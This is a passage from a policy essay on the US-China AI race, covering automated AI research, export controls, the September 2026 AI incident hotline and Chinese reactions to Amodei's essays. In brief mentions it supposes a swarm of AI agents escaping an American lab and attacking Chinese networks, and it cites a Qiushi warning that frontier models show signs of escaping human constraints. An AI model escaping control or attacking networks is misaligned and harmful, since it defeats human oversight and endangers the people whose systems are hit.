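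In Lifland's figures, delays also grow when AI does the research. A company that waits before using a better model starts the next improvement late and works on it with a weaker tool, so it is even later in starting the one after that. Slowing down therefore sets the leader back most during the period when Amodei thinks caution matters most.

AI that speeds up AI research has a less obvious effect on the gap between the leader and the follower. If both have equal resources, the follower reaches each stage the same number of months after the leader, but the difference in ability grows. A follower with fewer chips can run fewer AI researchers, so its lag in months grows too.

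A follower that steals the leader's best model can use it for AI research as well as in products, and can catch up this way if it has enough chips. The gap would also close if the leader ran out of easy improvements. Faster AI research probably favours the leader as long as it has more computing power and can keep its internal models secure. A company that cares about the American lead might do more for it by improving security than by skipping a two-week wait.

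### "A Cold War playbook"

Chinese officials and state media treated the September essay as an attack. The state-run Global Times said it contained so many measures against China that it was really a "Cold War playbook" for AI, ABC News reports. The Commerce Ministry called it further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by People's Daily Online, thought it was contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

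Amodei could consistently want both a deal with China and protection in case the deal fails. Rivals have often limited a weapon while competing over everything else. But Xiang has identified a real problem of incentives, which Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society also raised in an Associated Press story republished by ABC News. If the United States wants China to cooperate on the safety of frontier AI while restricting its access to computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

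A partial answer came less than two weeks later, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both announced the agreements. The American version uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses AI, because Trump dislikes the usual name, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains. Before the summit, economic officials had discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

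Neither government announced any limit on what its companies may build. A hotline helps if, for example, a swarm of AI agents escapes from an American laboratory and attacks Chinese networks, because Chinese officials could learn quickly that it was an accident. The hotline does not slow either country down, so agreeing to it required little trust.

Official Chinese warnings about the danger have since grown stronger. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese leaders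 are indifferent to the risk, but it is not a policy. American officials have also warned about AI while hurrying to build it.

### Do controls help or prevent an agreement?

Export controls could help the leader slow down by lengthening its lead, which would give it more time to negotiate before it has to speed up again. They also give the United States something to trade. It made one such trade with China in 2025, over chip-design software and rare earths.

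The controls work as a bargaining chip only if American officials are willing to give them up. Amodei does not propose that. In the November essay, he calls for the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". If the restrictions will stay in place whatever China does, China has no reason to accept limits to get them lifted. It would accept limits only if it feared the technology or an American victory.

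It is also unclear how much China would concede in return for access to chips. When the United States approved sales of the H200 to China, Chinese officials restricted purchases to protect Huawei. They would probably value lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory much more, but supplying these would do the most to end the American advantage, and the United States could not take them back if China later broke the agreement.

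Controls might do harm by increasing hostility and distrust. In the race model, they increase the lead, Δ, but they may also increase enmity, *e*. If controls doubled the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 while China's enmity doubled from 0.5 to 1, Δ/*e* would stay at 0.4 and the leader would have no more room for caution than before. Bauschard cites a more alarming possibility from a 2025 FP Analytics report. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AI as capable as people, they might act against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

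A follower that expects to catch up also has a reason to wait and negotiate from a stronger position, as the Soviet Union did when it rejected the Baruch Plan. Controls make waiting less attractive if they convince Chinese leaders that the gap in computing power will keep growing. They have the opposite effect if those leaders expect Huawei to solve its memory and manufacturing problems within a few years.

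So far, export controls don't seem to rule out modest agreements. In November 2024, two years after the first chip rules, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The September hotline agreement came within weeks of the American accusations about distillation. But both agreements required little of either government. A limit on training or on automated research would require China to accept that it might stay behind, and neither government has signed anything close to that.

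Export controls would also make such a limit harder to verify. Inspectors would want to count chips, but perhaps a million of the Nvidia chips in China were smuggled in, and their buyers have good reason to hide them. An agreement could replace smuggled chips with licensed ones that report their location. Chinese regulators, who were already suspicious of the H20, would probably object to that, and American officials would have to let China buy some of the computing power they have spent four years trying to withhold.
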